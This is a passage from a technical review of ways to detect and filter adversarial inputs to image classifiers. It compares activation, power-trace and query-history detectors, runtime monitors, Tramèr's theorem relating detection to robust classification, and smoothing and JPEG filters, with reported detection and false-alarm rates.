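Other detectors use activations, the values that a network's units produce as it processes an input. One distance-based score, local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how quickly the number of stored examples around an input grows with distance. If 10 examples lie within distance 1 and 40 within distance 2, the count grows with the square of the distance, as it would on a flat surface, and the dimension is 2. If 80 lie within distance 2, the dimension is 3. Adversarial inputs tend to have higher scores than normal ones. The detector computes the score at each layer and learns from examples of both kinds how to tell them apart.

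In the same comparison, this score detected an average of 93% of attacks on MNIST, 90% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet. It also flagged 14.5% of normal ImageNet photographs, whose activations are already widely scattered.

NIC, the detector that Ma and colleagues proposed, needs only normal inputs for training. It records the activations of each layer and trains a one-class classifier on them, which learns a boundary around one kind of data without examples of any other. It also checks whether the activations of consecutive layers form a combination that is usual for normal inputs. Modelling every pair of activations directly would be impractical, as one layer in the tests had 802,816 units. NIC therefore attaches a small classifier to each layer, which predicts the label from that layer's activations, and learns which pairs of predictions are usual.

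Suppose a network distinguishes birds, bats and dogs. One layer's features might suggest "bat" and the next layer's "bird", since both animals have wings, but a change from "dog" to "bird" would be suspicious. A final one-class classifier combines the results from all layers into a single decision on whether to raise an alarm, so the owner does not have to choose a separate threshold for each layer.

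The two checks are better at detecting different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the check on individual layers caught every image from the fast gradient sign method, which changes all the pixels slightly, but only 63% of those from an attack that changes a few pixels a lot. The check on consecutive layers caught 52% of the images from the first attack and 98% from the second. Together, the checks caught 100% from the first and 98% from the second.

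NIC also flagged every adversarial image in tests of changes that a perturbation budget doesn't describe well, such as dark spots resembling dirt on a lens, a small patch, and a uniform change in brightness. Each test used only about 100 adversarial images per network, so a detector with a true detection rate of around 97% could also get a perfect result. False alarms are the larger problem. NIC flagged about 4% of normal CIFAR-10 images and between 7.2% and 15.9% of normal ImageNet photographs, depending on the network, so nearly all of its alarms would be false when attacks are rare.

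### The path of information across layers

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) extends the comparison of consecutive layers to the whole network. For each input, it builds a graph of the units or groups of units that respond strongly. Each node stores summary figures, such as the average activation and the share of zeros, and each connection stores the weight between two nodes. A graph neural network then combines each node's data with its neighbours' and estimates the probability that the input is adversarial. The idea is that a small change to an image can alter which parts of the network pass information to each other, even if no single layer looks very unusual.

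This detector needs adversarial examples for training. For each of six attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, Ben Hmida and Khan trained it on 800 normal and 800 adversarial images and tested it on 200 of each. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught between 89% and 99% of adversarial images.

These tests were easier than most. The perturbation budget went up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual 8/255, and the detector was trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on. In a harder test, the detector was trained on attacks that use the network's gradients and tested on attacks that don't, and then the reverse. It caught 93% to 100% of them, which suggests it had learned something common to both groups. However, the reported percentages fit a test with only 30 adversarial and 30 normal images per attack. Zero false alarms among 30 normal images would not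 be surprising even if the true false-alarm rate were 5%.

NeuroTrace also did better than CIGA, an earlier graph-based method, with 99.75% against 90.09% on PGD. But CIGA learns only from normal inputs, while the version of NeuroTrace that achieved this result had trained on PGD images.

The method is too slow for most live uses. Building a graph for one small CIFAR-10 image took 16 to 21 seconds, and each graph used 5.3 megabytes. Ben Hmida and Khan also estimate 15 to 25 milliseconds per image for batches on a GPU, about a thousandth of the measured time, but don't explain the difference. They recommend the method mainly for audits and investigations after an incident, where a delay matters less.

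### Power consumption

A company that licenses a network may receive a sealed program with no access to its activations, but it can still measure how much power the chip uses. Power use depends partly on the values the chip is processing, because different values switch different transistors. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses this to detect adversarial inputs on microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in sensors and appliances.

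Before deployment, the owner puts a resistor in the chip's supply line and records about 100 power traces for each label while the network processes normal inputs. A filter removes most of the electrical noise. One trace becomes the template for that label, and the detector calculates how closely each of the others correlates with it. After deployment, if the network labels an image "deer", the detector compares the new trace with the deer template. An adversarial picture of a frog may get the label "deer" without producing the usual power pattern for deer. The comparison covers only the network's last layer, where the effects of adversarial changes were clearest.

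A statistical test turns the similarity into a probability, and the alarm goes off if fewer than 1 in 100,000 normal inputs would differ this much from the average. With 100 recorded values, that is a difference of about 4.7 standard deviations. This threshold assumes that similarities still follow a bell curve that far from the average, and 100 measurements are too few to check that.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers running networks that classify handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and spoken words. They used the fast gradient sign method and PGD with budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, and several Carlini–Wagner attacks. In 318,400 tests, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. If the false-alarm rate stayed near one in 100,000 in use, false alarms would no longer obscure even rare attacks.

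The result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state whether the normal inputs in the test included images that the network misclassifies. An ordinary frog that the network mistakes for a deer might also have an unusual power pattern. The tests also used timing signals to mark when the last layer was running. With a sealed program, the owner would have to find that part of the trace by its shape.

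Running the network takes 0.96 milliseconds, and running it with the check on the same chip takes 2.6 milliseconds. If the device sends the trace to a second chip over a slow serial connection, the total is 871 milliseconds. The device can release its answer immediately and check it afterwards, but then it may act on a wrong answer before the check raises an alarm.

The alarm also doesn't identify its cause. Paul and Zuzak point out that a hardware failure, an altered network or an ageing chip could also change the power pattern. They suggest recording new power traces periodically to keep up with gradual changes.

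### Similarity between successive queries

Attackers who can't see a network's weights often work by trial and error. Two common attacks, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, need roughly 20,000 to 35,000 queries to produce one adversarial image, and most of these queries are slight variations on the same picture. Stateful detection records past queries and looks for groups of similar ones, so it can flag an attack before it succeeds.

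Flagging queries for similarity alone causes many false alarms, because successive frames from a surveillance camera also look alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check on how the network's answers change over time. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, so the probability of the original label can fall steadily, for example from 0.98 to 0.95, 0.91 and 0.86. When a camera is watching a quiet street, that probability might just fluctuate between 0.97 and 0.99.

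The first check adds a secret random offset to the pixel values, rounds them to coarse steps, and samples short stretches of the image. For CIFAR-10, it takes 45 stretches and treats a query as similar if more than 33 match stored stretches. Once 15 similar queries have accumulated, the second check applies the Ljung–Box test, which shows whether earlier values in a series help predict later ones. The check raises an alarm if a series without such a pattern would give the same result less than 2.5% of the time.

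Lee and colleagues set these thresholds using ordinary images, camera frames and queries from one attack, then tested the detector on that attack and four others. They mixed the first 50 queries of an attack with 7,000 normal ones. On average, the detector caught nearly all the attack queries on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It flagged none of the normal queries on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, where some images had similar backgrounds. Blacklight, an earlier detector that relies on similarity alone, flagged 31% of normal queries on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet with its recommended settings. The new detector typically recognised an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, a tiny fraction of the queries an attacker needs.

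The camera frames in that test were in random order, which would hide any natural trend. In a separate test with 100 series of successive frames, the detector raised no false alarms. Footage from a moving car might be harder, because the frames look alike and the probability of "stop sign" should rise steadily as the car approaches one.

The detector also depends on the attacker having to query the target repeatedly. An attacker who crafts an image on a substitute network and submits it once leaves no series of queries to detect.

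The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 only. The networks and attack strengths vary between rows, so small differences in the results mean little. The figures for stateful detection refer to individual queries in a series, while the others refer to single images.

| Detector | Needed beforehand | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Normal images | 21% to 100%, depending on the attack | 4.9% | One extra run per simplified copy |
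| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Normal and adversarial images | 84% to 96% | 5.6% | Distances to stored examples at each layer |
| NIC | Normal images | 91% to 100% | 3.8% to 4.2% | 8% to 9% more time |
| NeuroTrace | Normal and adversarial images | 89% to 99% | 1% | 16 to 21 seconds per image |
| AdvScan | About 100 power traces per label | 10 attacks missed in 92,000 tests | None observed | About 1.6 milliseconds per image |
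| Stateful detection | Normal queries and one attack for tuning | 100% | 0% | About 2 milliseconds per query |

### Unfamiliar inputs and ordinary mistakes

An input is adversarial if someone has altered it to mislead the network, unfamiliar if it differs from the training data, and misclassified if the network's answer is wrong. These descriptions overlap, but an input can fit one without fitting all three. For example, a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly or misclassify one much like its training images. A detector measures only a symptom, such as an unusual activation, so it may respond to all three kinds of input.

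*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. After the network is trained, the monitor runs the training images through it again and records which units in a late layer are on or off. It keeps a separate list of these patterns for each label, using only images that the network classified correctly. If the network labels a new image "car" but the image's pattern is not close to any on the car list, the monitor issues a warning.

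The owner decides how many units may differ from a listed pattern. If the list contains 001 and one difference is allowed, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. With no differences allowed, a monitor for handwritten digits flagged 7.66% of validation images, and the network had misclassified 10.7% of those. Since the network misclassified 1.19% of images overall, the monitor caught about 69% of the network's mistakes. With two differences allowed, it flagged only 0.6% of images but caught about 16% of the mistakes. Even then, the network had classified more than two thirds of the flagged images correctly, so unfamiliarity is an unreliable warning sign of a mistake.

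Cheng and colleagues did not test adversarial inputs, and a later version of the monitor shows why it might miss them. On a test track, small changes in lighting set off false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) solved much of this problem by calculating how far each unit's value could move if every input value changed by up to a chosen amount. If a unit could end up either on or off, the monitor accepts both. This guarantees that no input within that distance of a training image, including an adversarial one, will cause a warning.

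The guarantee covers adversarial changes as well as changes in lighting. Suppose the monitored unit is the score of the two-weight classifier, the training input is (1, 1), and each coordinate may change by 0.4. The score can then lie anywhere between −0.2 and 2.2, so the monitor accepts both "on" and "off". It therefore accepts the adversarial input (0.6, 1.4), which scores −0.2 and is misclassified. Attackers usually start from new images, which the guarantee may not cover, but making a monitor ignore small changes makes small attacks harder to detect. The method worked well for its intended purpose, reducing false alarms on the track from 0.62% to 0.125% while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before.

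In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues describe SelfChecker++, a system designed to predict a network's mistakes. It compares each layer's activations with those from the training images and finds the label they most resemble. The system chooses which layers to use for each label by testing different combinations on validation images. If at least half of the selected layers point to labels other than the network's answer, the system normally raises an alarm, subject to a second check meant to reduce false alarms.

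Across three networks and four image datasets, SelfChecker++ flagged an average of 63.1% of wrong answers and 5.77% of correct ones. The rates varied widely. For one CIFAR-10 network, it flagged 52% of wrong answers and under 1% of correct ones. For a small network on CIFAR-100, it flagged 92% of wrong answers but also 48% of correct ones.

In a separate test with four attacks, SelfChecker++ caught 70.09% of the inputs that Xiao and colleagues labeled adversarial, with a 4.05% false-alarm rate. These inputs included ordinary test images that the network misclassified. That definition is reasonable for a tool that warns of wrong answers, whatever their cause, but it means that the 70.09% is not a detection rate for attacks alone and that an alarm gives a security team little evidence of an attack.

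After an alarm, SelfChecker++ generates a similar image that better fits the training data and classifies that instead. On the mixture of test and adversarial images, this raised average accuracy from 48.68% to 69.57%. Replacing every image, regardless of alarms, gave only 55.27%, because the generated images lose useful detail. Checking for an alarm takes 26 to 43 milliseconds per image, depending on the network, and generating a replacement adds 42 to 217 milliseconds.

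*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) also uses one check to detect both ordinary mistakes and adversarial inputs. The method uses a model trained on images and their captions to translate a network's internal features into concepts. If the network labels an image "truck", the features should fit "metallic" better than "ears". The check was about 80% accurate at detecting both kinds of problem.

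The same study found that about 90% of errors on adversarial inputs arose in the part of the network that extracts features, compared with about 40% of ordinary mistakes. This difference might help to tell the two apart, but where ordinary mistakes far outnumber successful attacks, an error in that part would be weak evidence of an attack on its own.

### A foggy sign, a scooter and an altered sign

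Three inputs to a car's vision system show how much the choice of monitor matters. None of the studies tested exactly these cases, so the likely alarms are inferred from how each monitor works.

| Input | Unlike the training images? | Wrong answer? | Made to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop sign in fog | Yes, if few training images had fog | Possibly | No |
| A scooter, for a network with no "scooter" label | Yes | Yes | No |
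| A stop sign with small, deliberate changes | Only slightly | Yes | Yes |

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs should flag the foggy sign, though the closest evidence comes from dark and icy scenes on Cheng's test track. The car can then slow down or rely more on other sensors, even if the network has read the sign correctly. An evaluation of SelfChecker++ would count an alarm on that correct answer as false. Detectors of adversarial inputs might also flag the sign, because fog changes brightness and NIC flagged every image in its tests of deliberate brightness changes, so an alarm from such a detector would not prove that someone had attacked the network.

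In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a network labels a scooter "car", but the monitor issues a warning because the activation pattern isn't on its list for cars. The scooter is a real object in an unaltered image. Feature squeezing could easily miss this mistake, because a network with no better label may also label the simplified copies "car". Checking the input again won't help either. The developers need to collect pictures of scooters and retrain the network. A rise in such warnings can be a sign that the roads no longer match the training data.

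The altered stop sign is the hardest case for a monitor of unfamiliar inputs because it is so close to an ordinary stop sign. Feature squeezing or NIC has a better chance of detecting it, since the small changes have to disturb the network's calculations enough to change the answer. In fog, waiting for another frame may be enough, because later frames should become clearer as the car approaches the sign. If someone has altered the physical sign, however, later frames will contain the same alteration, so several matching answers in a row would not make the answer more trustworthy.

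## How detection compares with adversarial training

Published results for detection and adversarial training are not directly comparable. Several detectors catch more than 90% of attacks on CIFAR-10, while the best adversarially trained network classifies about 75% of attacked images correctly. But most of those detection rates were measured against attackers who ignored the detector, while the 75% was measured against attackers who knew everything about the network. Detection looks like the easier task, because a detector only has to flag an altered image, while an adversarially trained network has to label it correctly. A fair comparison would use the same measure for both defenses and equally well-informed attackers.

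### Counting a rejection as a success

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, scores both kinds of defence by their robust accuracy with rejection. A defence succeeds on a test image if it meets two conditions:

1. It accepts the unaltered image and labels it correctly.
2. For every altered version within the perturbation budget, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

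The score is the share of test images on which the defence succeeds. The first condition stops a defence from scoring 100% by rejecting everything. A network that can't reject inputs succeeds only by classifying them correctly, so its score is its robust accuracy, and adversarially trained networks can be scored on the same scale. The score doesn't show how often the defence rejects clean inputs, so evaluators should report that rate too.

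The two-weight classifier shows how rejection can help. With weights (2, −1), the input (1, 1) scores 1, and an attacker can flip the answer with any budget above 1/3. If the classifier rejects every input with a score between −0.9 and 0.9, the attacker has to push the score down to −0.9 to get a wrong answer accepted, which takes a change of 1.9/3, or about 0.63, per coordinate. This nearly doubles the budget the attacker needs on this input. However, the classifier now also rejects the normal input (0.4, 1), which it would have correctly labeled "no" with a score of −0.2.

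Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10 with small adversarially trained networks. They tested two rejection rules. The first rejects an image when the network's confidence is low. The second uses a few steps of PGD to search a small area around the image and rejects the image if the predicted label changes there. The attackers knew which rule they faced.

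| Defence | Clean images rejected | Accuracy on accepted clean images | Robust accuracy with rejection, 8/255 | Robust accuracy with rejection, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 0% | 84.84% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| With low-confidence rejection | 13.00% | 90.55% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| With consistency rejection | 9.57% | 89.05% | 56.7% | 17.1% |

The consistency rule added nine points at the usual budget and rejected nearly one clean image in ten. The network had misclassified more than half of those images. The share of clean images that were accepted and classified correctly was about 80.5%, down from 84.84% without the rule. The confidence rule rejected more clean images and gained only 2.4 points.

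Chen and colleagues object that the measure does not penalize rejecting an altered image. If a car's vision system rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in, so an attacker who only wants to cause disruption has succeeded. On MNIST, a method called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and scored 75.5% at a budget of 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, some change of 0.02 or less was enough to make it reject, a weakness the score does not reflect. The toy rule has the same weakness, since a change of 0.04 per coordinate lowers the score of (1, 1) to 0.88 and triggers a rejection.

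Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated a stricter score, which counts rejecting an input with a very small change as a failure. With the cutoff for "very small" set at a tenth of the budget, the consistency rule still scored 56.7% on CIFAR-10, while CCAT fell from 27.7% to zero.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that rejection can gain only a limited amount. Anyone who has a detector (here meaning a classifier that can also reject) with a certain score at budget ε can build a classifier that never rejects and has at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2. The argument has three premises:

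1. The distance between inputs obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. This holds for the max norm and the L2 norm.
2. The detector succeeds on the original input x. It accepts x with the correct label, and it never accepts a wrong label within ε of x.
3. The attacker can move x by at most ε/2, to an altered input x̂.

The new classifier first runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the label the detector gives it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts and returns that input's label. If it finds none, it returns a guess.

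If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct by premise 2, since x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different accepted input, x′. But x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂, and x̂ is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is at most ε from x by premise 1. By premise 2, x′ also has the correct label. The new classifier therefore resists the attack on every input where the detector succeeds at the full budget.

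In the toy example, the rule that rejects scores between −0.9 and 0.9 withstands a budget of 0.6. An attacker with half that budget, 0.3, can turn (1, 1) into (0.7, 1.3), which the rule rejects because it scores 0.1. Inputs within 0.3 of this point have scores from −0.8 to 1. Of these, the rule accepts only those that score at least 0.9, and all of them get the answer "yes".

Tramèr compares the proof to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. If a device stores each bit three times, as 000 or 111, it can detect any two flips, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. It can correct only one flip, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is nearer.

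Nobody uses this classifier because its search takes too much computation. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to four brightness levels in either direction, it has nine possible values, and the number of possible images has more than 2,900 digits. Gradient methods can look for an image that the detector accepts, but when they fail, one may still exist. The theorem still shows that, given enough computing time, a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier without new training data.

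Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of it. It therefore accepts a wrong label at distance ε only if the classifier gives that label to every point within ε/2 of the altered input. One of those points is the midpoint between the altered input and the original, which the classifier labels correctly because it is within ε/2 of the original.

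This detector rejects many clean inputs, and its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues' consistency rule is a practical version of the same idea. They limited its search to a radius of 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) so that it would reject only about 5% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly.

### A plausibility test for published results

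By Tramèr's theorem, a detector that scored 90% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best such classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. The detector's result would therefore have amounted to a large advance in classification, though readers may find it believable because detection seems easy.

The comparison has to use the current leading networks, which have about 75% robust accuracy at the full 8/255 and about 94% to 96% clean accuracy. Their accuracy at 4/255 must lie between those figures, so 90% there is now plausible. A detector also has to score above 75% at 8/255 to improve on what those networks achieve without rejecting any inputs.

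Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. Most papers gave only detection and false-alarm rates, so he calculated a minimum score by subtracting the share of attacks missed, the false-alarm rate and the error rate on clean inputs from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 19%, 20% and 5%, which gives a score of at least 56%. The best classifier at half the budget had a robust accuracy of 10%.

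Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier well beyond the best then known. They include three that appeared earlier:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Score implied by published results | Best classifier at half the budget, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues' detector | CIFAR-10, L2 norm, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 norm, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
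| NIC | CIFAR-10, max norm, 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet, max norm, 2/255 | At least 68% | 55% |

Most of the papers tested a fixed set of attacks, so these gaps don't prove that anyone measured wrongly. Tramèr read the results as estimates of the worst case, and the test shows that this reading is probably wrong. One MNIST detector's perturbation budget exceeded the average distance from an image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often have submitted a normal picture of another digit, which no detector should reject. Passing the test is weak evidence for a detector, because a modest score can be wrong too.

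Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to lack data rather than computation. This answers the objection that a classifier with unlimited computing time might be far more robust than today's networks, in which case a detector that implies one would be no surprise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. The transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* also fits this view, since it became more robust when most of its training images were synthetic. Tramèr's answer is a judgement about current methods and is not part of the proof.

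Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, offer some support for the factor of two. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier scored 33% and the detector 32%. These results don't depend on how skilled an attacker is, but they come from only two defences.

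Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, used different definitions, which limit the computing power of both attacker and defender. They also found that, for classification, detecting attacked inputs is equivalent to answering them correctly. The equivalence fails for generative tasks, in which one input can have many valid outputs. Assuming that certain cryptographic tools exist, they constructed a generative task on which a defender can answer attacked inputs correctly but cannot detect them.

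Their revised paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), constructs generative tasks on which a defence that computes more after seeing the input beats every defence that publishes a fixed model. So extra computation at run time can, in principle, increase robustness. The tasks are artificial and rely on encryption, and the result doesn't cover image classifiers, but it weakens any general claim that only data matters.

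Tramèr's theorem also doesn't limit how well a detector could recognise adversarial patches. The theorem requires a measure of change that obeys the triangle inequality, but researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which doesn't. For example, two small patches in opposite corners of an image are each a small change, but together they don't form one small patch.

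### Detectors against informed attackers

Tests of published detectors are consistent with the theorem. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods, and none withstood an attacker who knew how it worked. Many also missed attacks by people who didn't know a detector was present. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought typical of adversarial inputs were not inherent to them. Later evaluations completely broke many of the 14 detectors in Tramèr's survey.

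Some defences failed more gradually. In its original evaluation, CCAT scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to the 47.6% of plain adversarial training. A stronger attack by Chen and colleagues reduced CCAT's score to 27.7%, far below adversarial training. At 16/255, the same attack reduced it from 38.2% to 8.8%.

Newer papers often test attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) tests four such attacks on a detector that owners can keep when they replace the main network. A detector that reads a network's activations normally stops working after such a change, because the new network represents images differently. GraphRectify keeps most of the old detector and trains a small adapter that converts the new network's activations into a form the detector can use.

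Across three image datasets and three changes of network, GraphRectify gave an adversarial image a higher score than a normal one in 87.7% of pairs, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch. When only 1% of the training data was available, GraphRectify did worse than that detector (76.4% against 78.9%). At a fixed threshold, it correctly classified 70.8% of images as normal or adversarial.

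That last figure allows a rough comparison with adversarial training. If half the test images were adversarial, the missed-attack rate and the false-alarm rate add up to about 58%. The networks also misclassified 15% of clean images. Adding these errors together, as Tramèr does, gives a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 27%. The true value could be well above that, because the sum counts some failures twice. Stronger attacks could also lower it, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far call for tests with such attacks.

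A second detector by the same researchers followed in November. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use a separate network, the verifier, to check the main network's answers. They start with a copy of the main network and train it on correctly labeled adversarial images designed to fool both networks. If the main network classifies an image as "deer" and the verifier gives "deer" too low a probability, the system rejects the image. During training, they also use activation signatures, patterns typical of each class, to make the adversarial images produce activations like those of real images from the wrong class. The finished system doesn't need the signatures.

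| Dataset | Clean images rejected | Successful attacks that got past the verifier, max norm | Same, L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.55% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5.13% | 56% to 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 5.32% | 51% | 38% |

Four older kinds of detector let through 97% to 100% of max-norm attacks when the attacker knew the detector. The verifier is clearly better, but more than half of the attacks still succeed against it. The L2 results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN show the known weakness of adversarial training against types of perturbation that were not in the training data.

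On CIFAR-10, the main network classifies 93% of clean images correctly, and nearly all attacks on it succeed. The verifier misses 57% of those attacks, so the combined system's robust accuracy with rejection is probably just under 40%. The adversarially trained networks in Chen and colleagues' tests scored 47.6% at the same budget without rejecting anything, and the leading networks score about 75%. The comparison is approximate because the networks and attacks differ. However, each attack on the verifier aimed at one assigned wrong label, and an attacker free to choose the easiest label should succeed more often, which would lower the combined system's accuracy.

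The verifier works because of adversarial training, not the signatures. When it was trained without adversarial images, it let through 99.8% of attacks in a CIFAR-10 test, compared with 53.8% for the full version. Removing the signatures reduced the share of attacks it let through on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%, although it also made the verifier less accurate on clean images. Chen and colleagues' consistency rule also relies on an adversarially trained network. The detectors that still work against informed attackers all use adversarial training.

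### Less informed attackers and later updates

In all these comparisons, the attacker can study the detector, but many real attackers can't. Some send the same altered image to many services and never learn why one rejected it. The higher detection rates in earlier tests are more relevant to such attackers, although Carlini and Wagner's results show that even an attacker unaware of the detector can get past a poor one.

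A detector can also stop an attacker who has to keep trying. Suppose a service blocks an account after its first alarm, and each attack has an independent 57% chance of getting past the verifier. The chance that five attacks in a row get past it is then about 6%. Adversarial training gives no warning, because a network that resists an attack returns the correct label and the attacker can try again. Blocking works less well against someone with a copy of the detector, who can test images privately and submit only those that pass.

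Detection also lets owners keep an accurate main network. On the same 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the main network in *Learning to Verify* was right 93.4% of the time and the verifier 85.7%, so replacing the main network with the verifier would lose nearly eight points of accuracy on normal images. Owners who use both keep the main network's more accurate answers but get no answer for about 5.5% of normal images. If a person can review those images and attacks are rare, using both may well be preferable despite the lower score under attack.

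Detection also makes updates easier, because neither of the 2026 detectors requires any change to the main network. This matters when the network has taken months to test or belongs to another company. On two of the datasets, GraphRectify's adapter needed only five rounds of training, each with at most 20 batches of 128 images. However, GraphRectify has to run the old network beside the new one on every input, and the verifier is a second network as large as the first, so both roughly double the computation for as long as the system is in use.

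## Filtering inputs before they reach the network

An input filter changes every input, and the network's prediction on the filtered input is the final answer. Filtering doesn't require detecting adversarial inputs, so it needs no alarm threshold and never rejects an input. Feature squeezing uses similar filters, but only to compare the network's predictions before and after filtering. Filtering also alters normal inputs, which can lower clean accuracy, and it gives no warning when an attack survives it.

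### Averaging and median filters

The simplest smoothing filter replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbours. If an attacker changes three neighbouring pixels by +ε, −ε and +ε, the changes average to ε/3, so smoothing reduces the size of the change at the middle pixel by two thirds. If the attacker instead changes all three by +ε, the average is ε and the filter removes nothing. Smoothing therefore weakens high-frequency changes, which alternate from pixel to pixel, and preserves low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the image. For the same reason, it also blurs edges, textures and small print in the original photograph.

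The two-weight classifier shows both effects. Suppose a filter replaces each of its two inputs with their average. The adversarial input (0.6, 1.4) becomes (1, 1), which scores 1, so the classifier again answers "yes". An attacker who knows about the filter can still flip the answer by lowering both inputs, but must lower each by more than 1, compared with a change of more than 1/3 without the filter. However, the classifier now receives only the average, so the normal input (0.4, 1), whose correct answer is "no", becomes (0.7, 0.7), scores 0.7 and gets a "yes". The adversarially trained weights (2, 0) made the same mistake. In a real image, an informed attacker can also change thousands of pixels smoothly, so the filter usually adds much less protection than in this example.

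A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood. If an attacker changes one pixel in three by a large amount, the median discards the changed value, while averaging keeps a third of the change. But if the changes are +ε, −ε and +ε, their median is +ε, while their average is only ε/3. Median filters therefore work better against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, and averaging works better against small alternating changes.

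### Bit-depth reduction and JPEG

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), which compares a retina-inspired defence with older ones, uses 3 bits instead of 8, which reduces 256 levels to 8, spaced about 36 brightness steps apart. If an attacker lowers a brightness of 100 to 92, the filter removes the change because both values round to 109. If the attacker lowers a brightness of 95 to 87, the filter enlarges the change from 8 to 36 because 95 rounds to 109 and 87 rounds to 73. An attacker who knows the levels can look for such pixels.

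JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, instead of the pixel values, to a multiple of a step size. The step is generally larger for finer patterns, which people hardly notice. With a step of 10, a strength of 42 rounds to 40. Adding 2 gives 44, which also rounds to 40, but adding 4 gives 46, which rounds to 50. In general, a change disappears if it is smaller than half the step minus the original rounding error, here 5 − 2 = 3.

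Changes that JPEG compression doesn't remove may still become less harmful. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined images altered to sabotage the training of image generators. After compression at quality 25 on JPEG's 100-point scale, the remaining differences from the clean images looked like random errors.

People who design changes to survive compression put them in the smoother patterns. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) does this to protect personal photos from deepfake generators, because social media sites compress uploaded photos. The protective changes kept their structure at quality 75 and 50. Compression can even make a network easier to attack. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) argues that it can move images closer to the boundaries between labels, so smaller changes can push them across.

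### Attacks that account for the filter

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) describes early tests in which Guo and colleagues applied cropping, rescaling, bit-depth reduction and other transformations to ImageNet images. The transformations were surprisingly effective against three attacks, especially when the network had trained on transformed images.

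*FAdeML* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) tested averaging filters on images of German traffic signs. The filters covered either 4 to 64 neighbouring pixels or a radius of 1 to 5 pixels. Three attacks common at the time, including the fast gradient sign method, were used to try to cause five specific mistakes, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. All the attacks succeeded when the attacker could insert the altered image after the filter. When the image had to pass through the filter, smoothing prevented the intended mistakes but left the network less confident. Stronger smoothing helped up to about 32 neighbouring pixels or a radius of 3 to 4 pixels. Beyond that, accuracy fell because the filter also blurred the features that distinguish the signs.

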